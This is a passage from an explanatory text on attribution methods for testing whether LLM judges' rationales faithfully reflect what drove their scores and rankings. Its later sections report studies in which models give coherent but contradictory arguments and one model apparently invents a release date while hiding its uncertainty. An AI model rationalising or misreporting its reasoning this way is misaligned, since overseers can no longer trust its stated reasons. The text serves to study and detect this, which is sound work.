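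Like single edits, single deletions can miss a factor that appears twice, such as a university named in two places. LIME, a widely used alternative, removes several parts at once in many combinations and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores:

$$E(z) \approx a + \sum_i b_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $b_i$ is its estimated contribution. The equation has the same form as the regressions that estimate a judge's weights over many items, but every version here comes from one text, so the contributions describe that text alone. The contributions don't have to add up to the score, as *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, points out.

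Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, used a version of LIME to find which of ten retrieved court passages influenced a model's answer to a legal question. A passage's similarity to the question was almost unrelated to its influence. The attributions also differed between models, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. An evaluator therefore can't infer what influenced a judge model from what looks relevant, or from another judge model's attributions.

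### Using gradients

Deletion needs a new run of the model for every part. A gradient method can cover every token at once. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how quickly the output changes as those numbers change. Multiplying the two gives the token's attribution:

$$S_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $f$ is the chosen output, such as the expected score. The result estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding were set to zero, assuming that the output changes along a straight line.

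*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies this method to a judge. It attributes the log-probability of the judge's decision to the tokens of the answer under evaluation, then converts the attributions into positive shares that add up to 1, which is convenient for training. An evaluator checking a rationale should use the unconverted attributions, because the conversion hides which tokens supported the verdict and which counted against it.

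The straight-line assumption often fails. If a proposal has more strengths than it needs for a 7, slightly weakening any one of them may not affect the score, so all of their gradients will be close to zero. Integrated Gradients, the method Nguyen used, addresses this by starting from a baseline input $x_0$, such as embeddings of all zeros, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input:

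$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions then account for the whole difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

This path also helps explain why Nguyen's rankings differed. At any one point, the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, so a simple gradient would rank the words identically for both. But the probability changes along the path, so the two versions weight parts of the path differently.

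In practice, the attributions may not add up to the difference in output. This happened when Nguyen's model, a mixture of experts that sends each token through only some of its components, switched components as the input moved along the path. Keeping the same components throughout substantially reduced the error. All gradient methods also need access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a judge available only through a commercial interface.

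### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. They start from a baseline, add the parts in every possible order, and average what each part contributes when it arrives. For $n$ parts,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts, $S$ is a set of parts already present, and $v(S)$ is the score with only those parts.

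Suppose an evaluator prepares a version of the grant proposal with no statement of aims and an applicant from a little-known university. This version has an expected score of 4. Restoring the aims raises the score to 6, restoring the famous university raises it to 5, and restoring both raises it to 7.1.

| Order | Aims add | Institution adds |
|---|---|---|
| Aims first | 6 − 4 = 2.0 | 7.1 − 6 = 1.1 |
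| Institution first | 7.1 − 5 = 2.1 | 5 − 4 = 1.0 |
| Average | 2.05 | 1.05 |

The Shapley values are 2.05 points for the aims and 1.05 for the institution, which add up to the full rise of 3.1 above the baseline. Deleting each part in turn from the complete proposal would lower the score by 2.1 and 1.1, a total of 3.2. The totals differ because 0.1 of the rise occurs only when both parts are present. Deleting either part removes that 0.1, so deletion counts it twice, while the Shapley values split it between the two parts. A rationale that praised the aims but left out the institution would omit about a third of the rise.

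As in the auction example, the answer depends on the baseline. In the evaluator's tests from an earlier section, removing the aims lowered the score by 2.1 points, but making them vague lowered it by 1.5. Substituting a little-known university lowered the score by 1.1, but leaving out the university's name lowered it by 0.9. Palikhe and colleagues list the lack of a clear baseline for text among the main weaknesses of Shapley methods. An evaluator should choose a baseline that matches the rationale's claim. For example, "The applicant comes from a leading university" implies a comparison with other universities, so the baseline should be another university rather than a blank space.

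Cost is the other main weakness, because an exact calculation needs a score for every combination of parts. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) illustrates the method with the sentence "I like apples", to which a reward model gives 2.1. Three tokens have only eight combinations, but a proposal with 20 sections has more than a million. In practice, evaluators group the text into a few large parts or use a sample of the combinations. (The next section applies Shapley values to ranked lists.)

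### Testing an attribution

An attribution can be wrong, just as a rationale can. The usual test takes the parts that it ranks highest, called $r$, and makes two comparisons:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the parts an attribution ranks highest are removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when only those parts remain, and should be small. If an attribution ranks the proposal's aims first, its comprehensiveness is 7.1 − 5 = 2.1 and its sufficiency is 7.1 − 6 = 1.1. An attribution that ranked the university first would have a comprehensiveness of 1.1 and a sufficiency of 2.1, which is worse on both measures. Pawar and colleagues used much the same method to test the factors that models named for their risk ratings.

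Removing almost any text damages an input, so a large fall in the output doesn't establish that the attribution found the right parts. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each attribution with random choices. They keep the 20% of tokens that it ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the model's prediction survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

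Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its original answer, $s(x^r)$ is the score with only the chosen tokens left intact, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score for an empty input. They repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an attribution picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". An empty input scores 0.50. When they deleted the other words, the score was 0.72, which kept 79% of the original margin over the empty input, and the attribution beat 92% of the random sets. When they replaced the other words with words from unrelated examples, the score was 0.61, which kept only 39% of that margin, and the attribution beat 68% of the random sets.

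Basu and Chakraborty ran both versions of the test on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used one attribution method based on gradients and another based on attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence implies another and whether a film review is positive. The table gives some of the win rates.

| Model and task | Attribution | Deletion | Replacement |
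|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The first row has the largest gap, at 44 percentage points. An evaluator who used only deletion would conclude that attention explained Llama 3.2's answers slightly better than gradients did, while one who used only replacement would consider attention useless. But gaps this large were unusual. In 23 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the attention method fell in both versions on the same side of 55%, Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence.

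Neither version is consistently stricter. Deletion tended to give higher win rates for short texts, while replacement tended to do so for long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles normal writing. Essays and grant proposals are also long, so the results for short texts may not apply to them.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English results were below 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty describe these attributions as worse than random. Most of these results were above 40%, so it is safer to say the attributions were no better than random. Fourteen of the 18 came from gradient methods, which often ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence highest.

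The random sets make a large difference to the conclusions. In a separate set of 120 tests on the reasoning steps of ten frontier models, Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with the older approach, which uses the raw fall in the output. The two disagreed in 53 tests, and in 49 of these only the older approach gave a favourable result.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether attributions were more faithful when they matched the words that people had highlighted as reasons. For three models on the sentence pairs, faithfulness was unrelated to this match, with correlations below 0.04. Agreeing with a sensible rationale therefore does not make an attribution more trustworthy.

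All of these tasks had a fixed set of answers. To test an attribution of a judge's score, an evaluator could replace $s$ with the expected score, and should remove text in more than one way. Testing by deletion also favours attributions that were calculated by deletion, because the test repeats part of the calculation.

### Components of judges and reward models

With access to a model's weights, an evaluator can also divide a score among the model's internal components. This is simplest for a reward model, which computes its score from its final internal state, a list of numbers $h$, by the formula $r = w \cdot h + b$. Each layer adds something to that state, so the score divides exactly:

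$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the state before the first layer, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $\ell$ add to the state. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately.

An exact division can still mislead about causes. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) applied this division to two reward models and found that the last layers received most of the credit. He then replaced each component's output for the better of two answers with its output for the worse one, and measured the change in the score. The size of this change had an average rank correlation with the attribution of −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. In one comparison, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing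 the first MLP's output changed the score by 30 points, though its attribution was unremarkable.

These correlations come from only three pairs of answers per model. The 30-point change is also hard to interpret, because the scores of two answers in that category typically differed by about 6 points. The first layer's output mostly encodes which words are in the text, so swapping it probably gave the later layers a mixture of two texts, which they would never receive in normal use.

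Mukherjee and Sitaram have stronger evidence from 41 judges. They compared the same kind of attribution with the effect of switching components off and found a rank correlation of 0.31. The attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final result, but 82% of the effect behind biased verdicts passed through later components.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, attribute the expected score to the connections between components. They use pairs of prompts that deserve different ratings. For each connection, they multiply the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving one:

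$$\text{importance} = \nabla R \cdot (S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}})$$

To test the result, they ran a model on the second prompt of a pair while restoring the most important connections to the values they had on the first. Restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected score between the two prompts in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. Restoring random connections had hardly any effect.

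Feldhus and colleagues also found that a model's ratings and its yes-or-no verdicts rely on the same components at first, then on separate ones for each format. They attribute inconsistent answers to the separate components. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. If this account is right, a score depends partly on how the model converts its assessment into a digit, and a rationale about the text alone would leave that step out.

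Other studies trace how specific flaws or biases affect the verdict. *Beyond Scores* (2026) finds that two models trained to rate summaries process different types of planted error differently. An error that makes a sentence harder to read affects how the models process the neighbouring words, while the effect of a content error stays concentrated on the altered words. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a small group of components that account for much of the preference for answers in a particular position. Switching these off reduced the preference by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random components.

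A judge can also contain information that doesn't determine its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with people 46% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the judges' internal activations agreed 85% of the time, or 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. A judge could therefore detect a real weakness, base its verdict on something else, and still mention the weakness in its rationale. So finding a representation of the thin budget inside the grant judge would not confirm that the budget lowered the score.

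### Features that correspond to topics

A rationale refers to aims and budgets, not to layers, so a direct comparison needs internal features that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is one way to get them. It is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text:

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$, and $z_j$ is how strongly the text activates the feature. Training encourages each feature to respond to one recognizable subject. In a reward model, the feature's contribution to the score would be approximately $z_j (w \cdot d_j)$. Nadaf describes this calculation but had not yet carried it out.

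In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used such features to check a model's account of its own forecasts. They gave Gemma 2 9B *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and asked whether each would increase or decrease 14 economic quantities, such as employment and the AAA bond rate. The model answered P for an increase, N for a decrease or U for uncertain.

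A ready-made autoencoder for this model has 131,072 features, many of them about subjects such as cooking or sport. Chen and colleagues had another language model write short texts on 46 economic topics, and kept the 7,278 features that responded strongly and mainly to one topic. They then attributed the model's preference for an increase over a decrease, $\ell = \log p(P)/p(N)$, to each feature:

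$$c_j = \sum_s z_{js} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{js}}$$

where $s$ runs over the tokens of the article. This is the gradient method described above, with internal features in place of words. For each topic, they took a weighted average of its features' contributions.

In a separate prompt, the model chose relevant topics from a list of all 46 and gave them weights adding up to 100. For each of the 14 quantities, Chen and colleagues correlated the topics' average stated weights with the average size of their internal contributions.

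The abstract reports "a stark disconnect" between the two, but the results section says they "agree only partially". The second description fits the evidence better, because the correlation was statistically significant for ten of the 14 quantities, all except state and local government consumption, residential investment, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the AAA bond rate. With 46 topics, a correlation of about 0.29 is significant at the 5% level, so some of the significant correlations may be weak, and some of the non-significant ones may be only slightly weaker.

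Chen and colleagues compared the model's forecasts with weights it stated in response to a different prompt. In that prompt, they asked for the weights before the prediction and included a list of topics that was not in the forecasting prompt. The stated weights are therefore not explanations of those forecasts. A mismatch could mean that the model misdescribed its forecasts, or that it handled the two prompts differently.

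The internal measure is also an estimate. It covers one layer and about 6% of the autoencoder's features, and it assumes that the forecast changes linearly with each feature. It may also understate the influence of some topics. Chen and colleagues averaged the contributions of all the articles in a month before taking the absolute value, so a topic that raised half the forecasts and lowered the other half could appear to have no influence. The stated weights are always positive, so they cannot cancel. Each topic's internal score is also averaged over its features, not summed, so a topic with many influential features might score no higher than a topic with only one.

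Agreement is no easier to interpret, because common sense alone could produce reasonable weights, just as it could produce the hotel models' reasons. The correlations also use averages over the whole sample, so they are weak evidence about any single forecast.

Changing a feature gives more direct evidence than attributing a forecast to it. Chen and colleagues gave the model a sentence about the 2008 housing crisis and asked for a short explanation. The model forecast a rise in the Treasury bill rate on the grounds that investors would seek safe assets, although greater demand for Treasury bills would lower the rate. The researchers then increased the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. The model now forecast a fall, on the grounds that central banks cut rates in a crisis.

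The explanation changed along with the forecast, so the model was not repeating a fixed story about housing crises. But it gave its forecast first, and may then have found a reason for the new one. An experimenter could test this by keeping the original forecast and increasing the feature only while the model writes its explanation. If the explanation then mentioned central banks, the feature would be affecting the explanation directly, despite having played no part in the forecast.

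## Explaining a ranking

A feature can raise an item's score without helping it outrank any other item. Suppose the grant judge gives three proposals, A, B and C, expected scores of 7.1, 6.9 and 5.0, and clear aims add one point to each. Without that point, the scores would be 6.1, 5.9 and 4.0, in the same order. Suppose also that a sound budget adds 0.5 points to A's score and nothing to the others. Without it, A would score 6.6, which is below B but still 1.6 points above C. The aims contribute twice as much as the budget to A's score, but the budget puts A above B, though not above C. An explanation of A's rank therefore has to specify which proposal A is above.

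A feature's effect on a ranking also depends on whether the feature changes for one item or for all of them. If only A's aims became vague, A would score 6.1 and drop to second place. So A needs clear aims to rank first, even though they give it no advantage over B, whose aims are just as clear. The explanation "A came first because its aims are clear" is true if it means that A needed clear aims to rank first, but false if it means that they distinguished A from B.

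### Scores, ranks and margins

ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018), in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, described the problem while working on the news service Blendle. In their example, an article's score is $0.2x_0 + 0.3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the top article has the highest value, 1, on all three features. The feature $x_2$ supplies half of its score. But $x_2$ can never fall below 0.6, so lowering it as far as possible leaves the article with 0.8 and still in first place. Lowering $x_1$ to 0 leaves it with 0.7, behind the next article. Their method, LISTEN, therefore changes one feature of an article and measures how much the ranking changes.

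The LISTEN paper rejects explanations of the form "A is above B because…", which become cluttered when the list is long. It also shows readers only the features that raised an article's score, to avoid telling people that they are seeing an article because they disliked its topic. The paper accepts that such a message could be faithful, so this choice puts plausibility ahead of completeness. Readers did not behave significantly differently when they saw LISTEN's explanations instead of manually written ones, which suggests that reading behaviour is a poor guide to faithfulness.

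A feature's weight in the scoring formula can be equally misleading. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with eight college applicants, whose scores are 0.4 times their grades plus 0.4 times their test result plus 0.2 times their essay mark. The top six all have grades and test results that add up to 9, so each gets 3.6 points from these two features. Their order depends entirely on the essay, which has the smallest weight. In a real ranking of computer science departments, interdisciplinary research contributed most to Texas A&M's score, but research on computer systems contributed most to its rank.

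To explain why one item is above another, ShaRP uses the lower item as the baseline. With a weighted sum, this simply divides the margin between the two scores:

$$s_i - s_j = \sum_k w_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is item $i$'s value on feature $k$ and $w_k$ is the feature's weight. One applicant, Bob, has 4 for grades, 5 for the test and 5 for the essay, while another, Kat, has 5, 4 and 2. Bob's lead of 0.6 consists of −0.4 from grades, +0.4 from the test and +0.6 from the essay. *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026) does the same for a recommender system, splitting the difference between two candidates' scores among features with readable descriptions.

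*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) argues that opposing factors should not cancel out in an explanation of a ranking, since both influenced the contest. If each factor's share depends on the size of its contribution, regardless of sign, grades and the test each account for 29% of the influence on Bob's lead over Kat, and the essay for 43%. A rationale that listed only Bob's strengths would leave out that his grades counted against him.

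Comparing two items also creates a problem for Shapley values. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) points out that treating the items' features as separate inputs gives two values for each feature, and that these values can change if the items swap places. It solves this by removing a feature from both items at once.

### Dividing the credit for a whole order

Shapley's rule divides a number, but a ranking is an order. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, turn the order into a number by measuring how closely the ranking produced by a set of features $S$ matches the original. They hide the other features from every item and compute

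$$v(S) = \tau(\pi, \pi_S) = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where $\pi$ is the original ranking and $\pi_S$ is the ranking with only the features in $S$. This is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Shapley's rule then divides $v$ among the features as it would divide a score.

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, replace tau with a measure of how useful the ranking is, usually NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain):

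$$V = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_j \frac{\text{rel}_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

Here $\text{rel}_j$ is the relevance of the item in position $j$, and $Z$ is the largest possible value of the sum, so a perfect order gets 1. If the items have no relevance labels, the ranker's own scores serve as $\text{rel}_j$.

The choice of measure can reverse the explanation. Suppose the methods of the three grant proposals add 2.0 points for A, 2.3 for B and 0.4 for C. Adding the points for the aims and for A's budget, plus 3.6 points that all three share, gives the scores of 7.1, 6.9 and 5.0. The table shows tau and NDCG when the judge sees only some of the features. Tau counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant, and NDCG is averaged over the possible orders of the tied items.

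| Features shown | Order | Tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or aims only | All tied | 0 | 0.967 |
| Methods | B, A, C | 0.33 | 0.995 |
| Budget | A, then B and C tied | 0.67 | 0.991 |
| Methods and budget | A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

With tau, the budget gets two-thirds of the credit and the methods one-third. With NDCG, the methods get 56% and the budget 44%, because putting B ahead of A lowers NDCG only slightly when their scores are so close. The aims get nothing in either case. An applicant who just missed first place would be more interested in the tau split, and a funder who wants strong proposals near the top would be more interested in the NDCG split.

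Chowdhury and colleagues require an attribution to satisfy four axioms, which they adapt from Shapley's:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the value with all the features and the value with none.
- Missingness: a feature that never changes the value gets zero, as the aims do here.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same attribution.
- Monotonicity: if a feature always adds at least as much in one ranker as in another, its attribution there is at least as large.

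Only the Shapley value satisfies all four for a given measure of value. They also require that the measure never fall when an item becomes more relevant or when a more relevant item moves up. They say NDCG qualifies, but it can break the first of these requirements. If C's relevance rose to 9 while C stayed in third place, NDCG would fall from 1 to 0.94, because a better order would be possible. This does not affect the attributions, since an explanation holds relevance fixed while the features vary.

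Heuss and colleagues say that RankingSHAP inherits the four axioms from Shapley values, while Chowdhury and colleagues say that it breaks all of them. Heuss and colleagues are right about the method as they define it, because Shapley's theorem applies to any numerical score, including tau. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a different formula, which compares the ranker's order with that of a simpler model fitted to imitate it. The two groups' methods differ instead in what they count as a good match.

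### How well the attributions work

Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on an invented hiring formula whose biases they knew. The formula adds up skills, experience and grades, then multiplies the total by 0.7 for graduates of one university and by 0.1 for candidates who do not meet the job requirements. Graduates of another university are exempt from the requirements.

In one list, where every candidate met the requirements, RankingSHAP gave the requirements an attribution close to zero, while ordinary Shapley values for the candidates' scores still ranked them as important. When the list included an unqualified graduate of the favoured university, RankingSHAP gave the university a high attribution and the requirements a low one. An auditor who compared the two lists could see that the requirements mattered little in the first because everyone met them, which is legitimate, but mattered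 little in the second because the ranker favoured a university, which is suspicious. The other tests of RankingSHAP used decision-tree rankers on standard search data, and none involved a language model.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested four rankers on search queries. One was BM25, an older formula based on matching words. The others were versions of the language models BERT, T5 and Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to score documents. The features were the words in the query and documents. To measure fidelity, Chowdhury and colleagues added up the attributions of each document's words, sorted the documents by that sum, and used Kendall's tau to compare the result with the original order. The table gives the results for MS MARCO, one of their two collections.

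| Ranker | RankingSHAP, 10 documents | RankSHAP, 10 documents | RankingSHAP, 100 documents | RankSHAP, 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| T5 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.39 means about 70%. RankSHAP did better throughout, but even its explanation of a long list was only approximate.

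The test also assumes that an important word moves documents up, but a feature can be important because it moves items down, as spelling mistakes might in a ranking of essays. RankSHAP would give spelling mistakes a positive attribution, since the judge couldn't reproduce the order without them, and the reconstruction would then put the essays with the most mistakes first. This may rarely matter for search words, but it would matter for the weaknesses that a judge cites.

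In a user study, 30 people saw sets of five passages with bar charts of the attributions, and tried to reproduce BERT's ranking and guess the query. The average tau between their order and BERT's was 0.56 with attributions from RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP, 0.47 with RankLIME and 0.23 with random attributions. The random score is well above zero, presumably because people could also read the passages. Similarity between the guessed and real queries was 0.69 for RankSHAP and 0.58 for RankingSHAP. Chowdhury and colleagues report that RankSHAP beat the strongest alternative by 19.1% in the ordering task, but that matches its advantage over RankLIME. Its advantage over RankingSHAP was about 8%.

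Three of these rankers are language models, but they only score documents and don't write rationales. The attributions therefore describe their rankings but don't test whether language models explain their own rankings faithfully.

### When a model orders the whole list at once

All the rankers in these experiments score each item separately and sort the scores. Removing C could not change the order of A and B. But a language model can also read the whole list in one prompt and write out an order, such as "[2] > [3] > [1]". An item's standing may then depend on the other items, $x_{-i}$, and on the order $o$ in which they appear in the prompt:

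$$s_i = f(x_i) \quad \text{becomes} \quad s_i = f(x_i \mid x_{-i}, o)$$

*How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) rates sensitivity to input order as low for rankers that score items one at a time, medium for those that compare pairs and high for those that order whole lists.

Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, measured this bias in rankers that reorder search results. They placed the relevant passage in each of 20 input positions, and the existing rankers did worse when it came later. They also compared results for passages in the search engine's order with results for shuffled passages. The figures are average NDCG for the top ten results on ten datasets, multiplied by 100.

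| Ranker | Search engine's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ListT5 | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| First | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Their own method, DebiasFirst, trains the ranker on lists in which each passage appears in many positions, and gives more weight to position changes that the original ranker rarely made. This made the ranker steadier, but it did worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage was among the first three.

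The drops of up to 1.8 points are in average ranking quality (NDCG), so they do not show how many passages changed places. Two equally relevant passages could swap without changing NDCG. The rankers are also small, specially trained models (the last three have 7 billion parameters), and a frontier model might be less affected.

Qiao and colleagues suggest that models rank earlier passages higher because their architecture favours earlier text and because relevant passages more often come early in the training data. Position is a real clue to relevance when a search engine has already sorted the list. But if position helped put a passage first, a rationale that cites only the passage's content is incomplete.

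Sometimes a passage's place in the ranking doesn't depend on the model's assessment. The model may omit some passages, and programs commonly append these at the end in their original order. Long lists also have to go through the model in overlapping windows, for instance 20 passages at a time in steps of 10, so a passage's place can depend on which others shared its window. One remedy for position effects is to rank the list in several input orders and choose the ranking closest to all the results. That ranking may be more reliable, but a rationale from any single run was written for that run's ranking rather than the combined one.

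An evaluator can check for these effects by shuffling the proposals or removing C, then seeing whether A and B change places. If they do, a rationale that describes only A's merits cannot explain why A came first.

### Coherent arguments for contradictory answers

A model can also contradict itself when comparing just two items. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" in separate conversations. The 4,834 pairs covered facts such as the locations of rivers and the release dates of films, and exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. The models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

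Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, almost always denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, correctly reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 responses, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it persuasive.

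To exclude ordinary mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it meets three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions must differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model must lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points on that type of question, and the question it usually gets wrong must be the one whose correct answer goes against that leaning. The table gives the nine highest rates of unfaithful pairs, and how many of those pairs involved a change of argument or of the facts cited. Some involved both.

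| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Changed argument | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 78% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 45% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 19% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.25% | 50% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 76% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 41% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 22% | 68% |

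The other rates were 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o, 0.45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.37% for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had a rate of 0.25% with a large thinking budget and 0.04% with a small one. The lower rate with the small budget may come partly from caution, since the model gave no clear answer at least once on 27% of questions with that budget, compared with 6.5% with the large one. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

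Ambiguous questions could account for some of the lowest rates. A human check suggested that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, and better filtering had reduced the rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study. But ambiguity can hardly explain GPT-4o-mini's 13%, which fell only to 12.8% when the model could answer "N/A".

### Rationalization or faulty recall

The models may have recalled different facts when the wording changed, in which case their reasoning would faithfully reflect faulty recall. Arcuschin and colleagues give three arguments that this is not the full explanation.

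On particular types of question, the models' errors leaned consistently towards yes or towards no. Random failures of recall would not explain this, because they would make a model as likely to err in one direction as the other. This argument is weaker if a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls, because the errors would then be consistent too.

Some of the leaning is also detectable before the reasoning starts. Arcuschin and colleagues fitted a simple formula to Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations as it read the question. The formula accounted for 67% of the variation in how often the model said yes on types of question left out of the fitting. This was the best result from many layers and positions. It shows that the model contained information about the leaning, but doesn't establish that this information caused the answer.

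The strongest evidence comes from unfaithful pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, because differences in what the model recalled cannot explain them. These made up 18% of unfaithful pairs for the median model among eight with enough cases. In another 52%, only the facts changed, so faulty recall could explain those.

In one such case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking seems to have invented a release date rather than recalled one. It said in 25 of 25 responses that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, but said the opposite in 23 of another 25. It consistently dated *Taal* to 1999 and changed *Puratchikkaaran*'s date to fit its answer. It expressed uncertainty about the dates in 32% of its hidden reasoning but never in its final responses. When asked directly for *Puratchikkaaran*'s date, it gave years from 1987 to 2014 or said that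 it did not know.

Not every unfaithful pair is a rationalization, though. At least three-quarters of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithful pairs involved neither a new argument nor new facts. Some of the other patterns, such as repeating the same reasoning but failing to reverse the answer, look more like slips than rationalizations. Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not settled the direction of causality.

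The same test works for a judge's rankings, even though there may be no correct answer. An evaluator can ask the judge whether A is stronger than B and whether B is stronger than A, then add the probabilities it gives to "yes". If ties are impossible, a consistent judge's probabilities add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, they add up to 1.4, so the judge tends to agree with whichever claim it reads. The wording of the question may then have influenced the reasons it gives for putting A first. The test cannot show which answer is right, and a judge that passes it may still give false reasons.

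### Direct tests of written reasons for rankings

Few studies seem to have tested the reasons language models give for a ranking, and the available ones involve short lists or a single choice. Marioriyad and colleagues' label studies used two texts at a time, Tapwal and colleagues compared two summaries at a time, and the hotel audit required one recommendation out of five.

Besides swapping labels, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. With an ordinary prompt, this moved 4–11% of verdicts towards the padded summary, and 30–55% of rationales used language that matched the padding. A prompt that listed four criteria raised these figures to 9–14% and 48–70%. Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge commits to its evidence before choosing a summary, reduced the figures to at most 2% and 15–26%. Making one summary sound more confident had similar effects.

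These rationales may be partly faithful. If a judge prefers a padded summary and its rationale cites "detail", the rationale does indicate that the amount of text mattered, although it treats repetition as information. The percentages also lack confidence intervals and cover all the rationales, not only those where padding changed the verdict.

For a longer list, an evaluator could first check whether each reason for ranking one item above another refers to a real difference between them. If the model says it ranked A above B because A has a better budget, and A's budget is better, the evaluator can give B an equally good budget, have the model rank the list again in several input orders, and see whether A still ranks above B.

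## Predicting new scores from a rationale

A rationale for one score usually implies something about others. If a judge writes that a thin budget kept a grant proposal from an 8, a reader will expect a similar proposal with a sound budget to score higher. To test such expectations, researchers show a simulator (a person or another model) one item with the judge's output and rationale, and ask it to predict the judge's outputs on new items. They then repeat the test without the rationale. If the rationale describes what influences the judge, it should make the predictions more accurate.

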